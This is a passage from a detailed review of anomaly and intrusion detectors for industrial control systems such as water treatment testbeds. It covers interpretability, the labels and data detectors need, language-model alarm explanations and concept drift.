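Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that attribution methods address the wrong problem. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

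Her second point is that an accurate explanation can still leave out what matters. A saliency map of an image shows which areas affected the output, but not what the network did with them. In her example, the map for "husky" looks much the same as the map for "flute". Similarly, an operator who learns that LIT101 mattered doesn't learn how the detector used its readings.

Rudin rejects the usual defense of black boxes, that they are more accurate, for data made of meaningful variables. She argues that when many models fit such data about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable, though finding it can take more computing and expert work. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well.

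Process values are meaningful variables, and GeCo's results on water plants match what Rudin would predict for such data. Its results on the simulated power grid support her less clearly, because its extra detections there came with many more false alarms.

One reply to Rudin's objection is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that every simplification departs from the model somewhere, so researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. A technician needs to find the fault, and Fung and colleagues measured whether the list contained the altered process value, not whether it reflected the network's calculation. The two can conflict: if the network had responded to a pump downstream of the attack, a perfectly faithful explanation would send the technician to the pump.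 Rudin's objection is therefore strongest for an engineer deciding whether to trust or correct the detector, who needs to know what it computes, and weaker for someone who only wants a place to start looking.

The philosopher Alex John London gives a different answer in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked because they had good evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, a plant should choose the detector with the best record, even if operators can't read it. But drugs can be tested on thousands of patients, while no plant can collect thousands of real attacks, and testbed scores are a poor guide to performance in real plants. Reading the model is therefore one of the few ways to check a detector before something goes wrong.

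Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw the workings of a simple model could predict its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Pricing apartments is very different from running a waterworks, but the result is a reason not to assume that operators who can read a model will catch its errors.

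### Does readability survive thousands of rules?

Mined invariants test Rudin's position because an engineer can read each rule but may not be able to make sense of the whole set. At one minute per rule, an engineer would need about 12 working days to check the 5,805 rules that Feng and colleagues mined for SWaT, and about 37 days for the larger set of 17,737. Checking GeCo's 48 equations would take less than an hour.

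An operator responding to an alarm needs to read only the rules that failed, not the whole set. But mined rules overlap heavily, so a single event can break hundreds of them at once. This could happen when a reserve pump starts for the first time, having stayed off throughout the recording the rules were mined from. The operator would then face many statements about tanks, valves and flows that are clear but mostly irrelevant.

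Software could sort the failed rules by the process value they share, which would put the pump at the top. That amounts to an attribution method for rules, and like other attribution methods, it could rank a symptom first. It would be easy to check, though, since the operator could open any rule on the list. The complexity of rules also depends on who wrote them. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, who didn't find rules strictly easier to interpret than machine learning.

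An engineer can read and check a detector with one equation per process value, and an operator can understand its alarms. A set of thousands of rules is in practice too long for the engineer to read, and the operator can understand its alarms only when few rules fail together.

### Alarms in a language model's words

Several 2026 systems use a language model to turn a detector's output into sentences. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) measured the benefits and failures of this approach. Conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading comes from the process, the instrument or the data connection, and a language model then writes two or three sentences for the operator.

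Six automatic checks run on the model's text before the operator sees it. Among other things, the text must name the cause that the detectors chose, include only numbers found in the evidence, and recommend a check that fits the cause. If the text fails, the operator gets a standard template instead.

The four models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card inside a plant. On 260 synthetic incidents, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed the checks. Klymenko then rated 50 of them by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The other four all came from one model, which, for example, described growing noise as a constant offset. The checks also let through two explanations that wrongly said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds. The error got through because that number appeared in the evidence, as the time between the first trigger and the decision.

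Many explanations were safe but uninformative. For example, telling an operator that an instrument may be faulty adds little when the alarm already has that label. Only 14% of the smallest model's explanations included a measurement, compared with 65% of the largest model's, but the largest model took about 15 seconds per explanation and the smallest took a quarter of a second.

Klymenko gave the models the detectors' evidence, but not the detectors' decision, and had them identify the cause of each incident. They were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. With only the raw readings, two of the models gave "instrument" as the cause almost every time. Much larger models might do better, but plants that keep their data on site may have to use small ones.

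The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents. The checks required explanations to support the cause the detector gave, so every accepted explanation of those incidents supported the wrong cause. In Rudin's terms, these explanations were faithful to the detector but wrong about the plant.

Woo and colleagues give the language model more information. One model first writes a sentence about how each sensor normally behaves for a given state of each related pump or valve. During an alarm, a second model compares the present readings with these sentences. When an intruder forced MV101 open, the second model described the tank level as rising and unstable and named MV101 and P101 as the most likely contributors, which would have directed an operator to the right valve. This is only one example, and the paper reports no trial with operators. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with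 Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes only from a structured map of faults and required actions. The researchers found no invented equipment in the results, though their check was qualitative.

Kong and Youssef test faithfulness more directly, on a language model that classifies network messages. They change the evidence the model cited and find that its decision often depended on that evidence. They still describe the records as audit signals, not as full explanations for people.

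### Trusting too much and too little

A clear alarm helps only if the operator gives it the right weight. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A control room light showed only that the valve had been commanded to shut, but operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They trusted this simple indicator over high temperature readings in the pipe beyond the valve, which they attributed to a leak they already knew about.

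In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found the same tendency in a simulated flight task. Participants with a computer aid that was usually right missed events it failed to mention, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. This suggests that giving plant operators a ranked list could make them less likely to look at anything that isn't on it.

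People respond to fewer alarms when many are false. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) varied how often an alarm was genuine, and found that about nine people in ten matched their response rate roughly to that frequency. An alarm that is right one time in four would then get a response about one time in four, whatever explanation came with it. The number of alarms alone can also keep operators from responding. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

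These cases predate machine-learning detectors, and the laboratory tasks weren't process control. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) comes closer because it used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group worked from on-screen procedures. The other also had a suggestion box that gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and participants who agreed had to acknowledge the suggestion before following it. Such an experiment can measure over-reliance only if some of the suggestions are wrong. Klymenko's 26 incidents, each with a fluent account of the wrong cause, would be suitable material.

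## How much data, labelling and expert time does each kind need?

Some kinds of detector need recordings of attacks, which almost no plant has. Others need days of clean data, days of computing or a lot of an engineer's time. Papers on new detectors seldom account for these needs, partly because a testbed supplies both the attacks and the clean data.

### Why plants have so few labels

A label records what was happening during a stretch of data, such as normal operation, a clogging pump or an attack on the level meter LIT101. Labelling is easy on a testbed, because the researchers who force a valve open can write down the time. In a working plant, someone has to notice the event, find its cause and work out from the log when it began, even though a fault such as a pump clogging over several weeks has no clear start.

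Attacks are rarer than faults, and plants are reluctant to stage them. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that recording attacks on a real facility would expose and disrupt it, and might damage it. Plants also can't easily use each other's labels, because a detector trained on one tank learns that tank's limits.

This table compares what a plant must supply before it can switch each kind of detector on. The computing times are for SWaT.

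| Kind of detector | Labelled attacks | Recording of normal operation | Expert time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on attacks | Many, of every type it should catch | Yes | Labelling the data | Not compared |
| Neural network trained on normal data | None for training, often some for tuning | Clean and complete | Little | 2 hours on six graphics processors |
| Mined invariants | None for training, often some for tuning | Clean and complete | Checking thousands of rules | 9.5 hours on 128 processor threads |
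| GeCo | None for training, few or none for tuning | Clean and complete | Checking 48 equations | 15.1 hours on 128 processor threads |
| Expert invariants | None | Enough to expose bad rules | Writing and testing every rule | Almost none |

### Learning from labelled attacks

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Raman and colleagues report on one for SWaT, a neural network that found more than 99.93% of the known attacks with no false alarms but could not detect attacks missing from its training data. They concluded that it was infeasible to generate examples of every combination of components an intruder might tamper with. SWaT's 51 process values allow 1,275 pairs, without counting the different false values an intruder could send.

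Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested whether three published detectors could find attacks that were missing from their training data. They used network traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 packets belonged to attacks, of 35 types. When one type or category of attack was left out of training, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types. A recurrent network normally caught 90.3% of the packets that sent malicious commands to the pump and valve, but only 6.3% when it was trained without that category. Precision hardly changed, so a plant that judged the detector by its false alarms would not notice the problem.

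The detectors caught some unfamiliar attacks, mostly ones that a simple rule would also catch. Two of the three still flagged nearly every packet that used a command code absent from normal traffic. Among attacks that reported random pressures, they recognised impossible values such as 6.9 × 10³¹ without having trained on that attack, but missed most of an attack whose false pressures stayed within the normal range.

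The 2024 study by Wolsing and colleagues used the same pipeline data to measure how many examples such detectors need. Trained on all of the roughly 48,000 attack packets available, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) found 98.7% of attack packets. With 5,000 it found about 44%, and good results took more than 40,000. One attack produces many packets, so these counts are not numbers of separate incidents. The detection rate rose almost in step with the number of examples, which suggests that the detectors were memorising attacks. The random forest did learn one attack from about three examples, because that attack used a command code that never appears in normal operation, but an engineer could have written a rule for that code without any examples.

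### The label hidden in "unsupervised"

Most published detectors avoid the problem by training on normal operation only. Raman and colleagues tried four unsupervised methods on SWaT data and found that between 35% and 64% of their alerts were false:

- k-nearest neighbours, which measures how far a state lies from the most similar recorded ones: 34.87%
- isolation forest: 48.71%
- one-class support vector machine: 56.32%
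- principal component analysis: 64.21%

The paper gives no total number of alerts, so these shares can't be converted into a daily load for an operator. The shares also come from early attempts. Later in the same paper, a small neural network for each flow meter and level sensor, combined with CUSUM, caught 99.91% of the anomalies in those sensors with no false alarms. Each network used only its own sensor's past values, so it could miss a stealthy attack that only a comparison with other equipment would reveal. The method also didn't work for on/off valves and pumps. Still, this result and GeCo's four false alarms on SWaT show that training without attack labels doesn't in itself cause high false-alarm rates.

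Training an "unsupervised" detector does not require anyone to label individual readings, but someone has to confirm that the whole recording is normal, which amounts to one label covering a week or more of data. PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a guideline for industry from a British research centre, recommends starting with detectors that need few or no labels. It adds that a detector that learns normal behaviour first needs a dataset free of anomalies.

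An undetected fault in the training log does the most harm to the detector's ability to catch that same fault. At Buncefield, the tank gauge stuck repeatedly. A neural network trained on the site's logs might have learned that the level sometimes stays flat while a tank fills. A single stuck gauge in the log would have stopped a rule miner from learning the rule that could detect the next one. GeCo would have kept its equation but raised its alarm threshold. Rules written from the plant's design don't have this weakness.

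Wolsing and colleagues added two attacks to GeCo's training data for each of four datasets. F1 fell by four points on average. On three datasets GeCo found as many of the remaining attacks as before, or slightly more. On HAI the share it found fell by 12 percentage points, or about six attacks out of 48, which the researchers call a marginal loss. They conclude that training data need not be perfectly clean. That is reasonable for a brief disturbance, but they didn't test a fault that lasts through the whole recording, such as a meter that has read 5% low for years.

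### How long a recording is enough?

The 2024 study by Wolsing and colleagues also shortened the normal recordings for four detectors that train without attacks. On SWaT and BATADAL, each detector nearly reached its best score with about half of the data, which is three or four days for SWaT. On WADI, the mined invariants needed almost the entire recording, and both they and the neural network by Kim and colleagues were still improving when the data ran out.

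Scores often dropped suddenly as the recording got shorter, probably because shortening it had removed the only example of some routine event. Different detectors depended on different events. A recording's length doesn't show whether it is sufficient, so a plant would do better to list its routine operations, including rare ones such as cleaning cycles and reserve-pump starts, and check that each appears in the log.

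GeCo needs comparatively little data. When it was trained on a tenth of the BATADAL recording, about a month of hourly readings, its F1 fell by only 0.002 and its time-aware F1 by 0.048, while training took 84% less time. Results on SWaT and HAI were similar, but Wolsing and colleagues left out WADI because of its long training time. They also suggest a way to decide, without attack data, when there is enough training data: an engineer retrains on more and more data until the equations stop changing, which happened on SWaT after about 75% of the recording. This rule can't account for events that the plant has yet to record.

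### Tuning brings the attacks back

Detectors that train only on normal data still have settings that someone must choose, such as how far a reading may stray outside its recorded range. Researchers often choose the values that catch the most attacks in recorded data, so they still need attack labels for this last step.

The deployment study by Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector and dataset to measure how much tuning matters. Some detectors hardly needed it. One that learns only the highest and lowest normal value of each sensor reached a median F1 of 0.80 across these settings on SWaT, against 0.82 with the best settings. TABOR, which learns how long a tank normally takes to fill and which valve positions go with it, had a median of 0.15 and a best score of 0.79. A plant without recorded attacks would have little chance of finding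 TABOR's best settings.

The ten best combinations of settings from one plant's dataset did no better on average than random ones when applied to the other datasets. Tuning may also have raised the published score for mined invariants. Their developers reported finding 47% of WADI's attack seconds, while the median across random settings was 20%.

A plant can tune for false alarms without any attack data by running the detector on healthy data and counting the alarms, but it can't measure missed attacks this way. For GeCo, Wolsing and colleagues recommend starting with a safety factor of about 1.5 on the alarm threshold, which is close to what they used for SWaT, WADI and BATADAL but far below what they used for HAI. A plant like HAI that started at 1.5 would probably learn that it needs a higher factor from a run of false alarms in the first weeks.

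### Computing time

GeCo replaces expert time with brute-force computation. Its search on SWaT took 15.1 hours on a machine running 128 threads. WADI has 122 usable process values, compared with 48 for SWaT, and required about 42 times as many fits (73.87 million), which took 46.9 days. A plant has to run the search only once, since changing the alarm threshold doesn't require new equations. Checking live data takes well under a millisecond per reading of the whole plant.

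The number of fits grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of process values, because every value needs its own equation and each equation can combine up to three other values. At the speed it reached on WADI, GeCo would take about 580 years for a plant with 1,000 process values. If it tried only 30 likely inputs for each value, it would take less than six days. Wolsing and colleagues suggest restricting the search to nearby equipment, though this could miss relationships that aren't obvious. Someone would have to list the nearby equipment, so a large plant would still need some expert time.

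### What expert rules cost

The usual evidence that hand-built models take too much expert time is that specialists from Singapore's Public Utilities Board spent months on a failed model of SWaT. *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) attributes the failure to the plant's complexity but doesn't give the number of experts or the hours they spent.

Modelling the whole plant is much harder than writing rules for a detector. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that dangerous readings, which force the plant to shut down, would be rare. This required a model of the PLC programs and of the physics and chemistry of all six stages, and the pre-treatment stage alone includes several kinds of chemical dosing. They instead learned small probabilistic models from the plant's logs. A detector needs much less modelling, since GeCo only has to predict the next second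 and an invariant only has to describe one relationship. The failure is good evidence against modelling a whole plant by hand, but weak evidence about the effort needed to write a list of rules.

Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 published invariants for SWaT and had to discard 14 as duplicates and 16 for false alarms. That is nearly half, even though the plant has only 51 process values and researchers had studied it for years. Nobody recorded how many hours the invariants took to write. Finding the 16 that raised false alarms required plant data, so even a detector written entirely by experts needs a recording to test it on.

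### Language models that draft the rules

*INVARLLM*, first published in late 2024 and revised in 2025, has language models write the first draft of its equations. Each model receives the plant's documents, including diagrams and equipment tables. It lists every device, summarises each process, groups the sensors and actuators that should be physically related, and writes an equation without numbers for each group. For the SWaT tank, one draft equation gave the change in level as some multiple of the inflow minus some multiple of the outflow. GeCo had to search the plant's data to find the same relationship.

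Five models, among them GPT-o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposed 80 different equations for SWaT and 74 for WADI. The models agreed little, and at least 45 of the 80 SWaT equations were each proposed by only one model. The researchers then used plant data to measure how strongly the two sides of each equation moved together and discarded those with a weak relationship, leaving 38 equations for SWaT and 12 for WADI.

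The filter removed bad drafts, but it also discarded a good one, an equation linking the level in the first SWaT tank to the reserve pump, P102. The documents supplied this link, and the pump does draw water from that tank, but it never ran during normal recording, so the test found no connection. The filter also kept an equation that makes a water-chemistry reading, AIT402, proportional to a flow, though it's hard to see what physical law would require that. An engineer would still have to read both the accepted and the rejected drafts.

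The detector repeatedly fits the missing numbers itself on a moving window of 10 to 65 minutes. When an attack begins, the window contains both normal and false readings, no single set of numbers fits them, and the error jumps. Fitting the numbers from data keeps wrong figures in manuals, such as the tank limit of 1,100 litres that Umer and Jilani describe, out of the rules. The researchers needed no labelled attacks to set the length of each window, because they chose the shortest one that raised no alarms on normal data. But the alarm stops once the window lies wholly inside a long attack.

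The results for *INVARLLM* depend on whether they are counted by attack or by second. It caught most attacks on both testbeds, and it claims no false alarms because every alarm overlapped an attack. Counted by second, only 42.5% of the flagged readings on SWaT fell inside an attack, and the detector flagged 22% of all attack readings. Most of the wrongly flagged readings came just after an attack, when an operator would probably treat them as part of the same event. Still, an alarm can continue for most of an hour after the plant has returned to normal.

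SWaT may also be too easy a test for this approach. Researchers have published invariants for it since 2016, so the language models' training data may include some of them. Its documentation is also unusually thorough for a plant of its size. A harder test would use the drawings and manuals of an ordinary waterworks that nobody has written about, with the errors and missing pages such files tend to have.

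## What happens when the plant changes?

Almost every detector described so far compares live data with a model of normal operation that was fixed when a recording ended or an engineer finished the rules. The plant keeps changing afterwards as valves wear, analysers foul, managers move setpoints and contractors fit new pumps. Concept drift is a change over time in the data or relationships that a detector treats as normal. It affects both interpretable and black-box detectors, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to update them.

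### States and relationships

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish virtual drift, in which some states become more or less common, from real drift, in which the relationships between variables change. Their definitions concern classifiers, but they also apply to the SWaT tank. In a dry summer customers use more water, so the pump P101 runs more often and the tank is low more of the time. The tank still fills the same way, so this drift is virtual. If the inflow meter FIT101 starts to read high, the same flow gives a different reading, so the drift is real.

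The tank equation does not depend on how often the tank fills. A limit taken from the range of recorded levels fails once the level leaves that range, and a neural network may fail there too because it was not trained on such levels.

| Source of drift | Example at SWaT | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing or recalibrated sensor | FIT101 begins to read 5% high | The relationship between flow and level |
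| Ageing equipment | Valve MV101 takes 12 to 15 seconds to move, not 7 to 9 | The delay between command and flow |
| Season | P101 runs more often in summer | How often each state occurs |
| New recipe or setpoint | The fourth-stage tank works between 250 and 1,000 millimetres, not 800 and 1,000 | Which states occur |
| Replaced equipment | A new P101 pumps more water | The relationship between pump and flow |
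| Edited controller code | The PLC opens MV101 at 450 millimetres, not 490 | The control logic, but not the physics |
| Changed network | A wireless link replaces a cable | The timing of messages, but not the process |

Raman and colleagues trained AICrit, a detector that combines machine learning with knowledge of the plant's design, on SWaT data from 2015 and ran it during an event in 2020. By then the plant's operators were using a much wider range of levels in the fourth-stage tank, so AICrit raised alarms about acceptable behaviour. A valve, MV101, had also slowed down over the five years, which caused more false alarms.

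AICrit raised these false alarms even though it modelled the valve with a decision tree, which is fairly readable. A hand-written rule that allowed nine seconds between the command and the flow would have raised them too, until an engineer changed the limit to fifteen. The alarms were false only in that nobody was attacking the plant. A valve that takes twice as long to move may need maintenance, and Raman and colleagues recommend a monitor that reports such wear to operators.

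### A flow meter that reads 5% high

Suppose the true inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and FIT101 reads 2.625. As in the earlier CUSUM example, every figure here is illustrative except those in the tank equation.

A high limit on the tank's level still works because the level reading is correct. Whether a limit on the flow triggers an alarm depends on how tightly it is set. A limit of 2.6 would trigger one every time the tank fills, and a limit of 3 would trigger none.

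The tank equation multiplies the inflow by 0.192, so it now predicts a rise that is 0.024 millimetres a second too fast. That is far below the allowance of 0.3, so the CUSUM total stays at zero. Without noise, the meter would have to read about 60% high before the total began to grow. The detector keeps working, but nobody learns that the meter is wrong. The error is easier to see over a whole filling. While the level rises from 490 to 810 millimetres, the meter's readings add up to 16 millimetres more water than arrived, so a second rule that checked each filling as a whole could find the fault.

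The proper repair is to recalibrate the meter. If that has to wait for a shutdown, an engineer can replace 0.192 with 0.183 (0.192 divided by 1.05) and restore the old figure once the meter is recalibrated.

Nobody can work out in advance how a neural network will respond to the new reading, which lies outside its training range if the highest inflow in training was 2.5. Detectors that divide each error by its usual spread, such as Deng and Hooi's, can enlarge the effect. If the flow through an open valve normally varies by 1%, a 5% shift is five times the usual spread. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of sensitivity in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* when they applied a network trained on SWaT's 2015 data to a later recording. The network repeatedly raised alarms on AIT201, a water-quality analyser, and a few other sensors.

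Even so, a known calibration error doesn't require retraining, because the plant can divide the FIT101 reading by 1.05 before it reaches the network. Identifying FIT101 as the cause is harder and requires one of the attribution methods or a technician with a reference meter.

### A replaced pump

Suppose a contractor replaces P101 with a pump that moves 3 cubic metres an hour, up from 2.5. An alarm with an upper limit of 2.8 on the outflow meter FIT201 will go off whenever the pump runs, until someone raises the limit. With the inlet shut, the tank will drain at about 35 millimetres a minute, up from 30, but still within the rate-of-change limit of 40.

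The tank equation still holds because it uses the measured outflow, and the level doesn't depend on which pump moved the water. But a detector may also have a rule that predicts the outflow from the pump's state, say 2.5 when P101 is on. That prediction is now 0.5 too low every second. With an allowance of 0.1, CUSUM adds 0.4 a second, and the total passes a threshold of 6 after 16 seconds each time the pump runs. The engineer searches the equations for P101 and FIT201, finds this one and changes 2.5 to 3. With thousands of mined rules, the same search might return hundreds of matches, and mining the whole set again could be quicker.

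A network's training data probably never included P101 on together with an outflow of 3. Its errors may appear on FIT201, on the draining tank or on the next tank, which now fills faster. No single weight holds the pump's capacity, so the network can't be updated by editing one value. Scaling down the FIT201 input doesn't help either, because the water really is moving faster and the scaled reading would no longer agree with the tank levels.

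The plant therefore has to repeat the training process, from recording several days of the new normal operation to choosing a threshold, and then test the result. Until then, operators must either put up with false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more attacks. Updating the old network on recent data may be quicker than starting again. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence that uses a learned replica of the process, estimates that the work takes two to four days but did not measure it. In its simulations, the replica needed retraining once its pump and valve parameters were off by about 15%.

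### Weather and wireless links

Some drift comes from outside the process. In *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, Sobonski and Roedig (2024) modelled attacks on an autoclave, a pressurised oven used to cure or sterilise products, and compared simple methods, such as clustering and support vector machines, with an autoencoder. The simple methods performed very well, but fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge. The results support using simple methods, but not necessarily readable ones, since support vector machines are hard to read too. They also suggest that a more complex model won't by itself make up for training data recorded under too few conditions.

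Network changes affect detectors that watch the timing of messages. Lenz and colleagues simulated a control system in which they could replace cables with wireless links without altering the process. On two of the links they measured, messages arrived every 46.06 milliseconds on average over a cable, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds. Over a disturbed wireless channel, the average hardly changed, but the standard deviation rose to about 1.5. On a third link, the standard deviation was 0.02 over a cable, 0.12 over a perfect wireless channel and 0.67 over a disturbed one.

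A simple rule could flag any gap between messages that is more than three standard deviations from the wired average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the rule flags about 0.3% of messages over a cable. On the first link it would flag about 45% once the channel is disturbed, and on the third it would flag roughly 60% even over a perfect wireless channel. These figures are rough, but they show why Lenz and colleagues warn that a timing detector can't tell a disturbed radio channel from an attack. The rule has only two numbers and is easy to read, so an engineer could widen its limits within minutes, but an attacker could then delay messages further without being noticed.

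### How quickly detectors go out of date

Koistinen and colleagues' SWaT experiments provide one of the few measurements over several years. They set the alarm threshold so that about one reading in 1,000 would raise a false alarm, which is one every three hours at one reading per ten seconds. On data from 2017, the rate was about ten times higher, or three to four an hour. Their alarm rule responds to sudden rises in the anomaly score, which should make it less sensitive to slow drift, so a plain threshold might have done worse.

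The researchers then tried keeping the 2015 network but setting a new threshold from the 2017 data, and separately tried retraining the network on the 2017 data. Both methods kept false alarms down on recordings from 2019, but neither detected the attacks in those recordings well. They suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed between the recordings, which a new threshold can't correct for. The 2019 recordings last about four hours each and contain five or six attacks, so they are weak evidence about how many attacks an updated detector would miss.

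Detectors can also go out of date within days. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi and colleagues) applied one common score to the residuals of GeCo and four neural detectors, and set the threshold so that 99% of the normal training data fell below it. In the four-day SWaT test recording that immediately follows the training data, the neural detectors exceeded the threshold for 78% to 80% of normal time, or about 19 hours a day. GeCo exceeded it for 1.3%, or about 19 minutes a day. The common score is not the alarm rule each detector's developers designed, so these figures don't predict what an operator would see, but they do show that GeCo's residuals hardly changed while the networks' residuals changed a great deal. GeCo predicts only one second ahead from the latest measurements, which probably helps.

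Reports from working plants give the causes of false alarms more often than their rates. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector used in electricity production and attributes most of its false alarms to events unlike anything in the training data. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) found that detection rates on a simulated process did not carry over to a real plant, where the neural detectors had the lowest rates. The simulated process and the real plant both ran almost entirely at steady state, so results could differ at a plant that often changes products.

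### Tests for drift

A drift test checks whether the detector's model of normal behavior still fits the plant. Many established tests track a classifier's error rate, as Khan and Sadaoui explain, so they need correct labels, which plants rarely have. The alternatives compare recent data with older data or track the residuals.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of readings. It calculates the share of each set that lies below each value and reports the largest gap between the two shares. Raman and colleagues used it to confirm that the fourth-stage tank's levels in 2015 and 2020 had different distributions. They also describe later work in which Kravchik and Shabtai used the test to compare the training and test data of SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, left out the process values that differed most, and credited this with part of their lower false-alarm rate. The detector no longer monitors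 the values left out, as with the analysers that Nijsse and colleagues removed. With hundreds of thousands of readings, the test can also detect differences too small to matter.

The Page–Hinkley test checks for a lasting rise in an average. Here it is applied to the 5% meter error. Each value is the rise in level over one filling, calculated from the meter reading, minus the rise that the level sensor measured, in millimetres.

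1. Subtract the expected value, which is 0 for a correct meter, and a tolerance, here 4.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. Keep a note of the lowest total so far.
4. Report drift when the total is more than a threshold, here 30, above its lowest point.

| Filling | Value | After subtracting 4 | Running total | Lowest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
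| 2 | −3 | −7 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 (meter now 5% high) | 16 | 12 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 12 | 12 | −12 | 24 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 24 | −12 | 36: drift |

This finds the meter error after three fillings, whereas the second-by-second detector would miss it indefinitely. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the arithmetic is the same as CUSUM's. Quality engineers fix the expected value in advance, while drift-detection software usually uses the average of all the readings so far, and some versions give recent readings more weight.

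The choice of expected value matters when a fault develops slowly. Suppose the meter's error grows by 0.1 millimetres with each filling. If the expected value is fixed at 0, the test detects drift at the 65th filling, when the meter is off by about 2%. If the expected value is the average of the latest 50 fillings, it never lags the error by more than 2.45 millimetres. This is less than the tolerance, so the test never detects drift, however large the error becomes.

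*Metric Hub* (2026) lists further limits of the test. It tracks only the average, so it can miss a change in spread such as the one on the wireless links, and it needs a second copy to detect a fall in the average. Other drift tests also raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the population stability index, a popular measure, did so on nearly all of 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples. A statistical correction reduced false alarms for three other tests but made them less sensitive to real drift.

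### Adapting to a fault

A plant can update a detector on a schedule, when a test detects drift, or continuously (online learning). It can update the whole model or only the threshold. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of models that forecast demand on computer systems, updating when drift was detected required half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule, but accuracy improved for only about half of the time series.

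Every form of updating is limited because a slow fault, a slow attack and a harmless change can look identical from the data alone. A detector that adapts may learn the fault as normal, while one that doesn't may raise many false alarms. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes this ambiguity as inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together.

Shi and colleagues tested ways to update detectors on SWaT. In one experiment, they kept each detector's residuals and set the threshold from the previous 12 hours of scores. In another, they also refitted the description of normal residuals every hour from the previous 12 hours, but skipped the refit when more than a fifth of the latest hour looked anomalous. Each table cell gives the share of attack time flagged, then the share of normal time flagged.

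| Detector | Fixed threshold | Threshold from the last 12 hours | Guarded hourly refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 69%, 1.3% | 16%, 0.7% | 5%, 1.2% |
| NSIBF (neural) | 94%, 80% | 71%, 3.3% | 40%, 4.7% |
| FuSAGNet (neural) | 95%, 79% | 20%, 2.0% | 71%, 1.4% |
| Deng and Hooi's graph network | 93%, 80% | 16%, 10% | 35%, 1.3% |
| TranAD (neural) | 93%, 78% | 1%, 2.2% | 7%, 2.1% |

Adapting brought unusable false-alarm rates down to usable levels for two of the networks, though each needed a different method. It ruined GeCo, which had hardly drifted. This is partly because SWaT's ten-hour attack fills most of a 12-hour window and so becomes part of the normal reference. The safeguard against this stops working after 24 skipped refits, so a disturbance that lasts more than a day would eventually enter the reference.

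The best policy in the study was to update the detector only where the scores had stayed high for most of the recording. Averaged over 15 combinations of detector and dataset, this raised AUC to 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. But the researchers applied the rule to recordings that were already complete, and it transferred poorly to a batch distillation plant. There, updating improved results on only five of the 17 recordings the rule selected and worsened them on eight.

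Some designs have a person decide whether a change is a fault or a normal shift in operation. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data from a steel rolling mill, where switching to a new product can look like a failing bearing. A Page–Hinkley test detects the change, the model adapts to the new data, and SHAP then shows an expert how the model's use of each sensor has changed. In the paper's example, the contribution of one motor current turned negative when a bearing began to fail. An expert could act on that, but the model starts adapting before the expert decides, so a wrong or late decision leaves a detector that treats the bad bearing as normal.

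*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending anomaly decisions after a change of regime until the model has retrained. This avoids many false alarms but leaves the plant unwatched just after an unexplained change, which an intruder could cause on purpose.

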